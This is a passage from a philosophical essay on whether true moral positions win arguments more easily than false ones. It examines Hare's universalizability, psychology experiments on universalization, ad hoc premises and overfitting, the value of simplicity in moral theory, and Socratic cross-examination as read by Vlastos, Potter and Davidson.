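In another undated manuscript, *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery*, Lincoln writes that volume upon volume sets out to prove slavery a good thing, but we never hear of a man who wants that good for himself by becoming a slave. Fitzhugh knew of this difficulty. He mentions that many nations have allowed their citizens to become slaves to one another, but few chose to. He concludes that masters and slaves should be of different descent, partly because the slave will then "feel less mortified by his position". This concedes that the position is mortifying, which is a good reason for anyone to refuse it.

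Fitzhugh could still answer that slavery benefits the slave on balance, and he did claim that Southern slaves were better off than any free labourers in the world. If that were true, he would have no reason to fear trading places with a slave. But there is evidence about whether enslaved people were better off, including their own testimony and their attempts to escape. Pressing Fitzhugh with universalizability makes him rely on a claim that other people can check, even though it doesn't refute him.

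### The fanatic

Hare's *fanatic* admits that switching places with the other person would be terrible, but accepts it anyway. He might believe so firmly in being hard on debtors that he would go to prison himself rather than see them treated leniently. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* gives the example of a sincere Nazi, who would have to agree that others should kill him if he turned out to be Jewish. In 1963 Hare conceded that such people could evade his argument.

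Hare tried to close this gap in a 1972 paper and then in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The new version starts from what it takes to imagine another person's situation. If I fully know what it is like to burn at the stake, he says, I will want not to be burnt in that situation as strongly as the person burning does. A universal prescription covers every role, so I have to consider each one and give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them. My ideals count as preferences too, and are weighted only by their strength. The result is a form of utilitarianism on which the right action is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

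Suppose B's wish to see debtors suffer has a strength of 5, and A's wish to stay out of prison has a strength of 9. If B weighs both roles equally, he has to let A go. He can still favour prison only if his ideal is stronger than A's wish, and Hare thinks such fanatics are possible but rare. But if a second creditor shares B's ideal equally strongly, the total is 10 to 9 in favour of prison. Hare's method then supports the fanatics, so a minority with enough enemies would always be at risk.

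Hare could exclude preferences about how other people live, and he sometimes asks only for impartiality between people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to limit which preferences count and points out that having to choose among them is a problem for a theory that was supposed to follow from the logic of moral words.

The 1963 argument also needed repair because it works against true positions too. A judge who says that she ought to imprison a murderer would not want to go to prison in his place, so by step 5 she should withdraw her judgment. Kant had objected to the golden rule on similar grounds. If she must weigh every role, she can reply that the murderer's future victims want to live. But her defence then depends on how to combine different people's wishes, and Mackie denies that universalizability settles this. He says that if I imagine being Smith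 and Jones in turn, I may want each of them to have "a fair go", and may refuse to make Smith miserable so that Jones can be extravagantly happy. Hare replies that a fair go amounts to giving equal weight to equal preferences. A person could universalize sincerely and agree with either Mackie or Hare.

### Narrow principles and beings left out

Hare's distinction between universality and generality explains why a universal principle can still favour one group. A principle is *universal* if it refers to no particular individual, and *general* if it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "always tell the truth", but it is just as universal. A principle can therefore be very specific and still apply to everyone. A landowner can propose that anyone who owns more than a thousand acres should pay no tax, and truthfully say that the exemption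 is open to all.

Hare admits this in his reply to Mackie. A rule that forbids everyone to commit rape is universal in form, he says, but so is a rule that requires all women to yield to men's advances. He rejects the second rule because it would serve people's interests less well when everyone's interests count equally. The women's protection therefore depends on men imagining themselves in the women's place and giving proper weight to what they find there, rather than on the form of the rule. Likewise, the landowner must ask himself whether he would accept his exemption if he were a tenant with half an acre. This question is the main defence against narrowly worded rules, apart from the objection that they are less simple.

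Universalizability also leaves open who "everyone" is. In a debate about eating meat, both sides can agree that it is wrong to kill a being that counts morally merely for the taste of its flesh, and still disagree about whether pigs count. Hare answers that "I" does not mean "I, a human being", so a person can imagine occupying any position, even that of a stove or a tree. He adds that imagining being a stove or a tree is idle, because he could not care what happened to him if he became one. On this view, anything with preferences counts. Someone who thinks that only human beings matter will say that Hare has assumed the point in dispute, and citing the pig's preferences won't settle it. Zeno Vendler doubted that "I might be Napoleon" describes a real possibility at all, and "I might be a pig" is no easier to make sense of.

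### Whether people reason this way

Psychologists have found that some people do universalize, though in a form closer to "What if everyone did that?" than to Hare's reversal of roles. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues told participants about a lake where twenty people fish on holiday. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it.

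In one version of the story, none of the other nineteen people wants to use the hook. In the other, all nineteen would like to but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. John's action does no harm in either version. Even so, 76% of participants who read the first version found it morally acceptable, compared with 44% who read the second. The study excluded 394 of its original 1,000 participants because they failed questions about the story. Results were similar for stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams.

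Levine and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people imagine everyone *feeling free* to act. It would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but nothing much happens if everyone feels free to, since few people want the job. The researchers express the idea in a formula for the probability that a person finds an action acceptable:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*τ*(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *β*))

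Here *n* is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, *U*(*n*) is how well things would go for the group if they all did, and *U*(0) is how well things go if nobody does. *τ* is how much this difference matters to the person, and *β* is any general leaning towards disapproval. When *β* is zero, the probability is 0.5 for an action that would make no difference if all *n* people did it, and about 0.12 for one where the expected loss multiplied by *τ* is 2.

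Levine and colleagues tested whether participants were simply taking the other people's restraint as a sign of a local rule. They varied the danger to the fish but kept all the neighbours personally committed to traditional fishing. When heavy use of the hook would have destroyed the fish, 51% of participants found John's action acceptable, compared with 93% when no amount of use could harm the fish. The neighbours' example can't explain this difference because it was the same in both versions.

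In another experiment, John ran a tour boat, and a new motor oil raised his profits however many people used it. If all the fishermen used it too, the fish would die, which would hurt the fishermen but not John. His plan would still succeed if everyone followed it, so it passes the test that the false promise fails. Yet only 42% of participants found it acceptable when many others were interested in using the oil, compared with 71% when nobody else was. They seem to have cared about what would happen to everyone on the lake.

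Most people didn't change their answers, however. When the same participants judged John at six different levels of interest, 55% always approved and 18% never did. The remaining 27% varied their answers, and their approval dropped most sharply near the point where the fish would be in danger. Among 180 children aged 4 to 11 who heard two stories of this type, 143 gave the same answer to both. Of those who switched, 26 switched in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one.

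These participants were judging a stranger and had nothing to lose. B's position is harder because he has to give up a judgment that would benefit him. The experiments show that a sizeable minority of people find "What if everyone felt free to do that?" relevant without prompting, but not that anyone abandons a convenient moral view on hearing the answer.

Experiments on the *veil of ignorance* come closer to role reversal. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* describes John Rawls's original idea, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. Huang, Greene and Bazerman, in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), applied the idea to single dilemmas. They asked people what they would want if they didn't know which of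 those affected they would be, then asked for an ordinary moral judgment. People who had done the exercise were more likely to favour the option that helped the greater number.

The arithmetic in Push shows why. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people survives with probability 5/6 if the bystander pushes, and with probability 1/6 otherwise. A utilitarian will say that the exercise removed a bias. Mackie could say that it replaced six separate people with one gambler who gets good odds, whereas the man on the track is simply killed. Rawls meant the veil for choosing the principles of a whole society, and he rejected utilitarianism. So these results are evidence that impartial thinking can change moral judgments, but only someone who already thinks the utilitarian answer is right can take them as evidence that such thinking leads to the truth.

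### Which false positions the test can hurt

Positions that rest on special treatment for the speaker are the most vulnerable. Someone who says that he may evade taxes, although others in his situation must pay, has to find a relevant difference between himself and them, accept that they may evade taxes too, or accept that he must pay. Finding a difference is often hard, and letting everyone evade taxes would deprive him of the roads and hospitals he relies on. If morality gives nobody special treatment just for being who they are, such positions are false, and their defenders face a difficulty in argument that people who think everyone in that situation should pay do not.

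Many terrible positions don't depend on making an exception for oneself. Fitzhugh's defense of slavery rested on a falsehood about what it was like for slaves, and the sincere Nazi's position rests on an ideal he would die for. Universalizability also can't settle a disagreement between two impartial views, such as Hare's and Mackie's, although at least one of them must be wrong.

Asking people to apply their principle to themselves can force one defender of a claim to back down but not another. Two creditors might both say that debtors belong in prison. One is terrified of prison and has to back down. The other would rather go to prison himself than see a debtor let off, so he can go on arguing. The truth of the claim doesn't depend on which creditor makes it, so this part of the advantage depends on the speaker and is not structural.

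## Ad hoc premises and simpler moral theories

The slaveholder in Lincoln's note gives up each of his rules once it would also allow someone to enslave him. He could instead have kept the rule that lighter people may enslave darker people and added that nobody may enslave a white man. That exception would be an ad hoc premise, since he would add it only to escape Lincoln's objection. If false moral positions need more ad hoc premises than true ones, their defenders have more claims to defend, which gives true positions a structural advantage.

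A false moral principle can be expected to need ad hoc premises because it implies the wrong verdict in some cases. When an opponent finds one of these cases, the defender has to add an exception and explain why it applies there but not elsewhere. That explanation is a new claim, which may have counterexamples of its own. A true principle has no real counterexamples, so any apparent one comes from a mistaken intuition about the case.

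Suppose a true principle and a false one each imply a yes-or-no verdict about the same 100 cases, and the false principle is wrong about 20 of them. Suppose also that people's intuitions are wrong about a tenth of those 20 cases and a tenth of the other 80. The true principle then conflicts with intuition in 10 cases. The false one conflicts with it in 26, made up of 18 where only the principle is wrong and 8 where only intuition is wrong, so its defender has more than twice as many conflicts to explain.

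But moral errors may not be spread evenly. If people's intuitions are wrong about exactly the 20 cases that the false principle gets wrong, the false principle fits all their intuitions and the true one has 20 apparent counterexamples. Abolitionists probably faced something close to this when they argued with slaveholders.

### Counting premises

Each extra premise is another way for a case to fail. If a case needs five independent premises and each has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With only two such premises, the chance is 0.81.

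This comparison is fair only if the longer case needs all its premises. Two separate five-premise arguments for the same conclusion use ten premises, but the chance that at least one works is about 0.83, slightly higher than for the two-premise case. The comparison also assumes that the premises are independent. If all five follow from one underlying view, they may be true or false together, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 0.9. If they tend to fail separately, it could be as low as 0.5.

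Finally, comparing theories by their number of premises requires the premises to be equally likely. Five independent premises with a probability of 0.98 each have a joint probability of about 0.90, whereas two at 0.7 have one of 0.49. Ad hoc premises usually have low probabilities because nothing supports them except the wish to save the position, so adding one may lower the position's probability much more than adding an ordinary premise would.

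Even in a fair comparison, 0.59 is the probability that the argument works, and its conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. If the cases support opposite conclusions, the two figures can't both be right, because at most one case can have all its premises true, yet 0.59 and 0.81 add up to more than 1. An observer who first assessed the cases separately has to rule out the possibility that both work and rescale the remaining probabilities. This gives the shorter case a probability of about 0.64 and the longer one about 0.22, so the shorter case is about three times as likely to work.

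### Fitting the errors

Exceptions added to fit mistaken intuitions can also make a moral theory less accurate about new cases. Suppose the wrongness of an act equals the harm it does. Four acts do 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of harm, but we slightly misjudge their wrongness as 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The straight line that best fits these ratings misses all four, while a cubic curve can pass through every one. For a new act that does 5 units of harm, the line predicts a wrongness of 4.5, close to the true value of 5. The curve predicts −2.5, which would mean that the most harmful act was good.

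Statisticians call the curve's failure *overfitting*. Beckstead (2013) argues that the analysis of curve fitting applies literally to moral philosophy. Intuitions are the data points, and anything that makes them differ from the moral truth is a source of error. He thinks such error is widespread, citing the absurd social practices that people used to accept, psychologists' findings about bias, and deep inconsistencies among common moral convictions. He concludes that philosophers should not dismiss a theory over a few counterexamples, and should give less weight to its fit with intuition and more to its prior plausibility, which may include its simplicity. Beckstead credits the comparison to Robin Hanson. Hanson's *Why health is not special* recommends preferring simpler moral principles the more error we expect in our intuitions.

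The opposite mistake is underfitting, which means choosing the simplest curve whatever the data. Nobody avoids it by ignoring intuitions altogether.

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, gives an example from Kant. One of Kant's formulations of the basic moral law forbids treating any person merely as a means. It makes no distinction between men and women, and it seems to condemn the unequal marriages of his time, which most people around him thought unremarkable. Kant nevertheless accepted the "superiority of the husband to the wife". Powers treats this view as an extra parameter that makes the theory fit a common judgment, without claiming to know how Kant reached it. With this addition, the theory also wrongly implies that women may have lower incomes and a smaller part in public life.

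In this example, the simpler theory is right and the exception is wrong. But someone who holds that we should always save the most lives might add that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Powers does not find that addition suspicious, and few people would. Both additions narrow a general principle to fit a popular judgment, so we cannot tell from their form which one is mistaken. We condemn Kant's exception mainly because we already reject inequality between husbands and wives.

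Scientists can break this kind of tie by holding back some of their data, fitting each model to the rest, and checking its predictions against what they held back. Powers doubts that ethicists can do the same, since it isn't clear which judgments to hold back or whether there are enough good ones to spare. A more basic problem is that we can't check whether it is right to divert a trolley the way we can check a forecast of clouds by looking at the sky. A test on new intuitions would reward a theory for predicting people's prejudices as much as for predicting moral facts.

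Powers therefore proposes selecting which cases a theory has to fit, and prefers those that a simple rule can generate, such as cases in which someone can harm one person to save many. The trolley literature has moved far beyond such cases. In one of Frances Kamm's, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people, and diverting the trolley would make it hit someone whose body would stop the tractor. Powers thinks a theory about harming one to save many may not need to get this case right. That seems sensible for a rough guide to action, but it gives debaters an easy excuse to dismiss awkward cases as too strange. Powers grants that some strange cases may turn out to be very important.

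Giving up a theory after a single counterexample is also risky. Williamson (2023) calls this danger *error-fragility* in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*. If 5% of our verdicts are wrong, independently of each other, a true theory tested on 20 cases has a 64% chance of meeting at least one false counterexample. In Horne and colleagues' experiments, one counterexample lowered people's agreement with a principle for hours. An audience that reacts this way will often turn against true principles. Defenders of those principles can keep the audience's support only by explaining why an intuition is mistaken, and that explanation may itself look like a patch.

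### Explanations that need fewer assumptions

*Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism* (Betz 2011) offers a different reason to avoid extra premises. People often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. A false hypothesis can also explain something very well, so this inference is not deductively valid. Betz argues that it is still reasonable for someone who wants a position with high *robustness*, meaning it is likely to stay consistent as new arguments appear.

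His measure of robustness counts the ways to assign "true" or "false" to every claim in a debate without contradicting any argument made so far. In one invented debate, two hypotheses compete to explain two facts. The first explains both, using only assumptions that everyone accepts. The second explains only one, through a chain of disputable assumptions. There are 84 consistent assignments, and both facts are true in 36 of them. The first hypothesis is true in 16 of those 36, the second in 12, and neither in 8. Once people accept both facts, the first hypothesis is therefore more robust, leaving more room for whatever else may come up. Before that, the second was more robust, because it was true in 40 of the 84 assignments and the first in 16.

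Betz also applies the method to a real case from the 1840s, when Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that childbed fever was more common in a maternity ward where medical students trained than in one where midwives did. One explanation was that the students examined women roughly. This depended on the assumption that the roughness made a difference, but midwives were just as rough, and childbirth itself caused worse injuries. The rival explanation, that students carried matter from corpses on their hands, faced no such objection and explained more of the evidence. It scores 0.30 on Betz's measure, and the rough-examination explanation scores 0.23.

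In ethics, moral judgments would have to serve as the evidence, as the recorded deaths did. If people wrongly accept those judgments as facts, the best explanation of them may be false, however robust it is. Betz himself says that the most robust position can be false, either because nobody has thought of the true hypothesis or because the true one looks implausible at first. People can also decline to explain the evidence at all.

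He also distinguishes between a simple explanation and a simple hypothesis. Utilitarianism is a simple hypothesis, but a utilitarian who wants to explain why the surgeon must not kill the patient has to add that the secret would get out, that people would avoid hospitals, and that the resulting harm would outweigh the four lives gained. Someone who says patients have a right not to be killed can explain the verdict in one step. A theory with more principles may therefore need fewer premises in an argument.

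### Complex truths and simple falsehoods

W. D. Ross defended a theory of that kind in 1930. He thought we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, repaying kindness, making up for wrongs we have done, and not injuring others. Each counts for or against an act, but another duty can outweigh it, and no further principle explains them all or ranks them. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* quotes Ross's remark that loyalty to the facts is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". If he was right, the moral truth is complex, and a preference for simple theories leads us away from it.

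Critics call such a theory a rag-bag, and *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism* (2009) sets out to answer that charge. Part of the answer is that a long list of duties need not be ad hoc. Ross's duty to keep promises, for example, seems plausible in its own right and applies to millions of ordinary promises. It has the independent support that an ad hoc premise lacks, and Ross did not add it to rescue his other duties from an objection.

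Ross's theory is more vulnerable where duties conflict. A follower of Ross can accept almost any verdict about a hard case by saying that one duty outweighs another. This flexibility, like that of the cubic curve, lets the theory fit every intuition, including the mistaken ones. The theory still rules out some claims, such as the claim that a promise gives no reason at all to keep it.

Egoism poses the opposite problem, because it is simple but most people hold that it is false. Its single principle is that each person ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. Egoists who want to avoid shocking conclusions do need ad hoc premises. They may say that murder is never in the murderer's interest because murderers get caught, and then that those who don't get caught suffer from guilt. But an egoist can also accept that murder is right whenever it is in the murderer's interest, which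 is consistent and needs no ad hoc premises. The view that nothing is right or wrong is simpler still, and Zhao calls it supremely consistent, simple and deep.

Defenders of simplicity reply that it is only one virtue of a theory, and that egoism fits our judgments too badly for its simplicity to make up for this. That is a good reply, but it relies on intuitions to refute the egoist.

It is also unclear how to measure simplicity. De Melo argues in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice* that an objective measure is hard to find. Simplicity can mean either fewer kinds of things or fewer basic concepts, and de Melo argues that we have no way to decide which should come first. We could reduce Ross's theory to a single principle, "Don't flomp", by defining "to flomp" as to break the strongest of his duties in the circumstances, but nobody would think this improved the theory.

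### When factors interact

One way to look for the exceptions a theory needs is to compare cases that differ in only one factor. If two cases differ only in distance and the verdict is the same, we conclude that distance doesn't matter. Singer's replies about the pond work like this. The method assumes that moral factors add up like weights on a scale, so that a factor with no effect in one comparison has none anywhere. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that this assumption is a mistake. *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates a similar point outside ethics with a team of mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

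Suppose the duty to rescue a child has a strength of 10, and falls to 6 only if the child is far away and many other people could help. The duty stays at 10 for a distant pond with one possible rescuer and for a nearby pond with a crowd around it. Someone who tests distance and the crowd separately will find that neither makes a difference, although together they weaken the duty to give to famine relief. Singer's separate replies about distance and the number of other possible helpers do not rule this out.

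The possibility that factors interact also helps people who hold false positions. Five yes-or-no factors form 31 combinations, counting single factors. Unger examined about twelve factors that differ between the pond and distant aid, and twelve factors form 4,095 combinations. A determined opponent of Singer can always claim that some untested combination excuses us from giving.

One way to limit this freedom is to demand a reason why the combination matters. When thousands of people could help thousands of others, for example, the reason might be that it is more efficient for each to look after those nearby. In a later book, which Zhao discusses, Kagan similarly rejects "dangling distinctions", whose relevance no more general moral distinction explains. He imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about whom to help fit a rule about skin colour perfectly. The fit does not justify the rule.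 Zhao replies that most of us accept some dangling distinctions even after reflection, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it. Kagan rejects that distinction too, so his test rules out a widely held view as well as the slaveholder's.

### One premise, two audiences

Whether a premise looks ad hoc also depends on who is listening. Someone might justify keeping money that would save a child abroad by claiming that distance matters morally. Villagers who believe that people owe most to those they live among might give this claim a probability of 0.9, since they already use that belief to explain why they help a neighbour before a stranger. At a meeting of an international charity, an audience that believes suffering is equally bad wherever it happens might give it 0.2, because to them it looks like an excuse for not donating.

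Suppose the case for keeping the money needs the claim that distance matters and one other premise, to which both audiences assign a probability of 0.9. The case then has a probability of 0.81 in the village and 0.18 at the charity. Singer's case needs the opposite claim, that distance does not matter. If it also needs one other premise at 0.9, its probability is 0.09 in the village and 0.72 at the charity. In the village, Singer therefore seems to be the one relying on an odd extra assumption.

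Moving the debate from the village to the charity doesn't change whether distance matters morally. Betz's account also makes the advantage depend on the audience, because it counts only disputable assumptions, and which assumptions people dispute depends on what they already believe. The advantage therefore goes to whichever position is closer to the audience's existing beliefs, which favours truth only if those beliefs are mostly true.

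Singer can do better in the village by testing the premise about distance on other cases. Suppose a neighbour's daughter moves abroad and falls ill. If the villagers think they owe her as much help as before, then their real concern was membership of the community. They may drop the claim about distance and say instead that "we owe more to members of our community", which is not ad hoc for them, since they rely on it every day. The test has improved their argument without bringing them closer to giving.

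### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widespread presumption among philosophers that simpler theories are better. Zhao gives a reason why simpler moral theories might also be more likely to be true. If two students hand in the same essay, they are far more likely to have worked together than to have each written it alone. Similarly, if injuring people, breaking promises and repaying kindness with indifference are all wrong, a single explanation would make the pattern less of a coincidence.

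Zhao notes that if *n* separate kinds of act might or might not be wrong, there are 2ⁿ possible lists of duties, but if a single feature makes acts wrong and there are *m* candidates for it, there are only *m* possible theories. Suppose *n* and *m* are both ten, and the two kinds of theory start with equal probability, divided evenly within each kind. A particular one-principle theory then starts out about 100 times as probable as a particular list, because it gets 1/10 of the probability given to its kind, while the list gets 1/1,024.

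That lead shrinks whenever the single principle conflicts with a judgment that the list fits. If each judgment has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, each conflict divides the lead by 19, and the simple theory stays ahead after one conflict but not after two. If the chance of error is 20%, each conflict divides the lead by only 4, and the theory stays ahead after three. These figures illustrate Hanson's rule and explain why philosophers who distrust intuition tend to like simple theories.

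The argument for simpler theories is weakest in the starting lead it gives them. Ross thought his duties were self-evident to anyone mature and attentive enough, so he would not give every list of duties the same probability. If he is 90% sure of each of his ten duties before comparing the theories, his list starts with about 35% of the share given to ten-duty theories. That puts it ahead of any one-principle theory that has a tenth of the share given to one-principle theories. A utilitarian can answer by being more confident in advance that suffering is the feature that matters. The two then disagree about how plausible each theory was to begin with, and counting principles won't settle that. Zhao accepts that the starting lead depends on what someone already believes about the complexity of morality and the reliability of intuition. He also argues that the case for simplicity presupposes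 moral facts for a theory to match, so a noncognitivist may have no good reason to value simplicity this highly.

Simplicity alone therefore favours tidy theories, including terrible ones. Powers would use it only to break ties between theories that are otherwise equal, which seems about right. Unsupported exceptions are better evidence of falsehood than complexity is, because a person who keeps adding them is usually either protecting a false principle or fitting a mistaken intuition. If the audience's moral errors are scattered, exposing these exceptions will help the truth more often than not. But if the audience shares a prejudice, the false position may need no exceptions, and the person telling the truth will seem to be making excuses.

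## Cross-examination: whether a true position can be refuted

The same premise can seem obvious to one audience and like an excuse to another, but Socrates thought he could argue without an audience's agreement. In Plato's early dialogues, he questions one person at a time and argues only from claims that person accepts, a method philosophers call the *elenchus*. If it works as Socrates thought, a good enough questioner can lead anyone who defends a false moral claim to contradict themselves, even if everyone in their town shares their view.

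Much of the modern debate about the elenchus goes back to a 1983 paper by Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of Greek philosophy. Wolfsdorf (2019), in *Socrates, Vlastos, and Analytic Philosophy*, sets out the steps as Vlastos understood them. The answerer states a thesis. Socrates gets the answerer to agree to further premises, then argues that these premises entail the negation of the thesis. Once the answerer agrees that they do, Socrates declares the thesis false.

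Socrates usually insists that answerers say what they really believe. When Protagoras offers to grant a point to keep the discussion going, Socrates refuses, because he wants to test what the two of them think rather than a supposition. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher* (1985), finds this requirement surprising, since we can learn that a set of claims is inconsistent without believing any of them. The requirement makes more sense if Socrates is relying on a fact about what people believe as well as on logic.

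### How Socrates refutes Polus

In the *Gorgias*, Polus says that doing injustice is better than suffering it. Socrates gets him to agree to three premises, from which the opposite seems to follow:

1. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is either more painful or worse.
3. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing injustice is worse than suffering it.

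A little later, after a similar argument about punishment, Socrates asks whether he has proved that what he said was true. Polus has no answer, but he still finds the consequences outrageous.

Polus could have given a better reply. Injustice may be shameful because it is worse for the victim or the city, but Polus was talking about what is better for the person who does it. If "worse" in step 2 means "worse for somebody", step 4 doesn't contradict him. So Socrates wins this exchange with a flawed argument, and he would have won the same way if his conclusion were false.

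Callicles, who speaks next, has a different complaint, that Polus should never have granted step 1 and did so only because he was ashamed to say what he thought. In Callicles' view, doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it only by convention, and by nature suffering it is more shameful. If he is right about Polus, Socrates' sincerity rule failed, because the refutation relied on a premise that Polus accepted only out of embarrassment. Shame had been part of the elenchus from the start. Mafra (2008), in *Refutação do discurso*, traces the Greek word to Homer, where it means the disgrace of someone who fails in a battle or a contest.

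### Which claim to give up

Even if Polus had been sincere and step 2 had been unambiguous, Socrates would have shown only that Polus could not keep both his thesis and his premises. *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (Potter, 1993) quotes Vlastos's point that, logically, Socrates has proved only that the thesis is "inconsistent with the conjunction of agreed-upon premises", and has given no reason for those premises. Socrates seems to know this, because in the *Protagoras* he asks which of two conflicting statements they should give up, and then gives up the one that Protagoras had proposed.

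Some scholars answer that Socrates never proves more than inconsistency. Vlastos himself thought so in the 1950s, as the Victorian historian George Grote had before him. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) attributes a similar view to Hugh Benson, who argues that Socrates' immediate aim is to refute the other person's claim to moral knowledge. On this reading, Socrates can show that Polus doesn't know what he is talking about, but Polus's thesis might still be true.

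In an essay that Mafra translates, Vlastos gives two reasons for giving up this view. The view left Socrates with no support for the moral convictions he lived by. It also didn't fit the passage in which Socrates says he has proved his own view true, which Vlastos had read many times without taking it literally.

In most of the early dialogues, according to Vlastos, Socrates rejects the thesis simply because he and the answerer are more strongly committed to the premises. Like consistency reasoning in general, that policy favours the truth only among people who are surer of their true beliefs. But Vlastos thought that by the time Plato wrote the *Gorgias* he had found a better justification, which needs two assumptions:

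- *Conflict*: anyone who has a false moral belief also has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
- *Consistency*: Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by the conflict assumption he would also have true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. The consistency assumption rules this out, so all his moral beliefs are true. He can therefore reject whichever of Polus's claims he disagrees with. If Polus takes back step 1 instead of his thesis, Socrates can look for other true beliefs that Polus holds and start again. This would explain why Socrates tells Callicles that unless somebody refutes his view, "Callicles himself will not agree with you, Callicles".

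If the conflict assumption holds, a questioner could refute any false moral claim using only true premises that its defender already believes, whereas a valid argument against a true claim always needs a false premise. If people tend to withdraw false premises when they think about them longer, true claims will do better in a long cross-examination.

But a questioner may still be able to use someone's false belief about punishment against their true belief about slavery. The conflict assumption also implies that anyone with even one false moral belief has inconsistent moral beliefs. Only someone with no false moral beliefs is completely safe from this kind of refutation, and Vlastos's Socrates needs the consistency assumption to conclude that he has none.

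Vlastos thought Socrates had inductive evidence that his own beliefs were consistent, because he had argued with many people and nobody had caught him in a contradiction. Potter objects that Socrates could have gathered this evidence only by using the elenchus, so it can't have justified him in using it to begin with. The evidence is also weak, because Socrates usually asks the questions and so mostly tests his opponents' beliefs. Wolfsdorf reports that most specialists of this kind reject Vlastos's solution.

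### Getting rid of the true beliefs

The main objection to the conflict assumption is that people can give up the true beliefs that would refute their false ones. Potter imagines a person with one false belief and a single true belief that entails its negation. The person notices the contradiction and gives up the true belief. The remaining beliefs are consistent but include a falsehood, which the conflict assumption rules out. So the assumption can hold only if some true moral beliefs are, in Potter's word, "ineradicable".

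Callicles is almost a counterexample. He denies the premise about shame that Socrates used to refute Polus, so Socrates has to start again with other premises. Another counterexample would be someone who concludes from Singer's argument that it is fine to leave the drowning child in the pond, since that person has given up a belief that nearly everyone takes to be true.

Giving up a premise can also be the right response. Deane (2011), in *Does Socrates Vindicate the Coherence Theory of Truth?*, describes a dinner party at which John, who owns a small business, says he believes that women deserve equal pay. His former employee Jane gets him to agree that people act on what they truly believe, and that he hires women because they work harder for less money. John is embarrassed, but he keeps his belief in equal pay and decides to change his hiring practices and start closing the gap. Like Callicles,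 he keeps his thesis and gives up something else, and logic alone does not show that John's choice is the better one.

Potter considers two ways to ensure that people keep the true beliefs they need. One is never to give up a belief that other people share. This would work if everyone started out with the right beliefs and nobody had yet lost any, but Potter points out that we gain and reject beliefs for as long as we can reason. Everyone might also agree on something false.

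Potter prefers the idea that moral truths form a connected whole. Facts about where different people are sitting are largely independent of each other, but what justice is may depend on what is good, and courage and piety may be connected to both. Socrates argues that the virtues are a unity. If a few moral truths entail all the rest, and we can't give up those few, anyone who rejects one of the others contradicts themselves. Potter suggests we might hold on to these central truths because they are in our own interest.

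This makes the conflict assumption more plausible, but false moral views can also form a connected whole. An aristocrat may believe that honour matters more than life, that an insult destroys honour and that only blood restores it. These beliefs support one another, and he also has an interest in keeping them if people in his circle shun anyone who refuses a duel. To defend Socrates, we would need a reason to think that true moral beliefs are harder to get rid of than false ones.

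### Davidson's defence

Davidson offered a reason that applies to beliefs of every kind. He grants that the elenchus by itself leads at best to consistency, which he thinks is not much comfort, because some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we may discard true ones instead. But Gjesdal (2014), in *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*, quotes his view that the method depends on there being "enough truth in everyone" for us to hope that it can teach us how to live.

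Davidson bases this on his theory of how we understand one another. Suppose a stranger talks about "foxes" and says that they are made of china, that they have spouts, and that his aunt fills hers with boiling water. It makes more sense to conclude that he means "teapot" by "fox" than that he has extraordinary beliefs about foxes. To work out what people mean, we have to assume that most of what they say is true. Someone can be wrong about foxes only if they are right about enough other things for their beliefs to be about foxes.

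Silva Filho (2002) reports in *Davidson* that the essay on Plato ends by referring to Davidson's "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", which defends this view. Davidson argues there that many other beliefs support each belief we hold, and that someone whose beliefs are coherent is entitled to assume that they are not all badly mistaken. Vlastos could use this to defend the conflict assumption. If true beliefs greatly outnumber false ones, a false belief is likely to conflict with several of them. Suppose it conflicts separately with five. A person can restore consistency by giving up either the false belief or all five true ones, so anyone who wants to change their mind as little as possible will give up the false one.

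But few of our beliefs are about morality. If someone has 1,000 beliefs, and all 20 of their moral beliefs are false, 98% of their beliefs could still be true. They would know that children can drown in ponds, but this knowledge wouldn't contradict their view that there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown.

We can extend Davidson's argument to moral words. If a stranger used "wrong" for kindness and honesty, and "right" for murder, we would soon suspect he had swapped the two words. So we have some reason to think nobody we can understand is mistaken about every moral question. But a slaveholder who condemns theft, lying and murder among his neighbours clearly means what we mean by "wrong". His belief that he may own people is one mistake among hundreds of ordinary moral judgments, and we can easily understand it.

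That belief may well conflict with many of his other beliefs, such as that it is wrong to beat people, take their wages and sell their children. By the reasoning about the five conflicts, he should give up slavery. But he can also resolve all the conflicts by adding that these rules don't apply to the people he enslaves. This takes one change of mind, as giving up slavery would, and it lets him keep his plantation. For Davidson's argument to help, this exception would have to conflict with other beliefs that the slaveholder is unwilling to give up.

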